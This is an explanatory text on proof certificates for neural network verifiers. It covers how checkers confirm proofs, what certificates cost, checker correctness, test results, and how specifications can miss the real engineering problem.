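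The first case uses the fact that h2 is at most 2. *PICID* (2025) explains how a certificate records such facts as lemmas. A lemma proves a limit on one variable, then applies a rule to derive a limit on another. Here, x1 − x2 is at most 2, so the ReLU rule implies that h2 is also at most 2.

In general, the constraints in a case have the form A·x = 0, with every variable between a lower and an upper limit. A certificate is a list of multipliers w for which (w·A)·x is negative for every x within the limits. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The verifier can obtain them while solving the linear program, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare numbers.

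The checker does not need division, so its arithmetic is more stable than the verifier's. If a rounding error leads the verifier to close a case wrongly, the multipliers fail the check and the user receives a warning. This prevents the verifier's rounding errors from producing false proofs, but the certificate still describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its results.

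### The cost of certificates

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* reports minimal overhead for the ACAS Xu networks. But certificates can become extremely large, because each final case needs its own multipliers and the verifier may record many lemmas that the proof does not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary parts, which reduces proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

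Producing certificates also slows the search. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), large proofs increase memory use, and developers have to switch off some of a verifier's optimisations because the proof format does not support them. The paper proposes proving the specification on a smaller, simplified network and then showing that the result also holds for the original, but describes this as work in progress.

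The checker can contain mistakes too. Marabou's original checker is part of the verifier's own C++ program, so users have to trust that code as well. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, and proved it correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). This extra assurance can make checking slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users save time by choosing faster, unverified data structures or accepting parts of a proof without checking them.

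Duong and colleagues chose a much shorter certificate, which contains the tree of splits but no multipliers. For specification A, it would list only the three on/off cases in the table. Their checker rebuilds the constraints for each case and uses Gurobi, the commercial optimiser, to confirm that no violation exists. The checker has about 800 lines of code, but its verdict also depends on Gurobi, a far larger program. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors.

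The approach was tested on 400 robustness specifications that hold for 16 image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds to verify each specification, produce the certificate and check it.

| Networks | Problems | Completed with NeuralSAT and the new checker | Completed with Marabou and its checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |

This comparison covers both the verifiers and the checkers, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from checking. A more informative measure of the new checker is the share of proofs it confirmed, which was between 93.7% and 99.4% across two settings each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

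The checks on the remaining proofs ran out of time, some because the tree had more than 10,000 cases and others because a few cases were hard to solve. With each verifier's best settings, NeuralSAT produced an average of 95 cases per proof, compared with 230 for α,β-CROWN. But the problems NeuralSAT passed to the solver had more undecided neurons, 601 on average compared with 414. A verifier that finishes quickly by leaving difficult cases to a powerful solver may therefore produce proofs that take longer to check.

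The checker supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. It does not yet support residual networks, such as the ResNets in the competition, although Duong and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding them. Vision transformers would also need certificates for curved functions and products. The largest network in their test has 1.7 million parameters, about an eightieth as many as VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

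Certificates for quantitative guarantees would need more checks. To confirm PV's bounds on a violation share, for example, a checker would have to verify the result for every settled box, the probability of each box and the final sum.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof matches a specification, so it can't detect that the specification omits something important. A verdict can also depend on how the verifier reads the specification file. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no precise grammar, and each team wrote its own program to read it. Small differences between these programs could lead two verifiers to check different statements from the same file. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express specifications that involve several networks or nonlinear formulas.

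A better language still requires someone to write the right statement. Several competition benchmarks show how much can change between the engineering problem and the specification:

- **Electricity grids:** The specification limits how far a network's proposed power settings may break physical constraints. Its authors adjusted the limits and the permitted changes in demand according to whether a simple attack could find a violation. A proof therefore does not establish that the limits are safe for a real grid.
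- **Drone stability:** The specification describes the drone's motion with a second neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight. The proof covers this approximation and does not account for its errors.
- **Databases:** The original system uses a tree of networks, in which one network chooses the next. The benchmark's authors replaced the tree with a single, larger network because the original was inconvenient to verify, so the verdicts apply to the replacement.

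The sentence classifiers have a similar gap. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. For each question, variations were generated, converted into lists of 30 numbers and enclosed in the smallest box that contains them. A user may still phrase the question so that it falls outside the box, and the verifiers' results do not measure what share of real users' questions fall inside the boxes. To find out, developers would have to collect such questions and test them.

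For quantitative guarantees, the input distribution can also be wrong. In Boetius and colleagues' fairness tests, restricting the inputs to realistic ranges reversed some of the verdicts. Even if a checker confirmed every calculation in both versions, only data about the people affected by the network's decisions could show which distribution resembles them.
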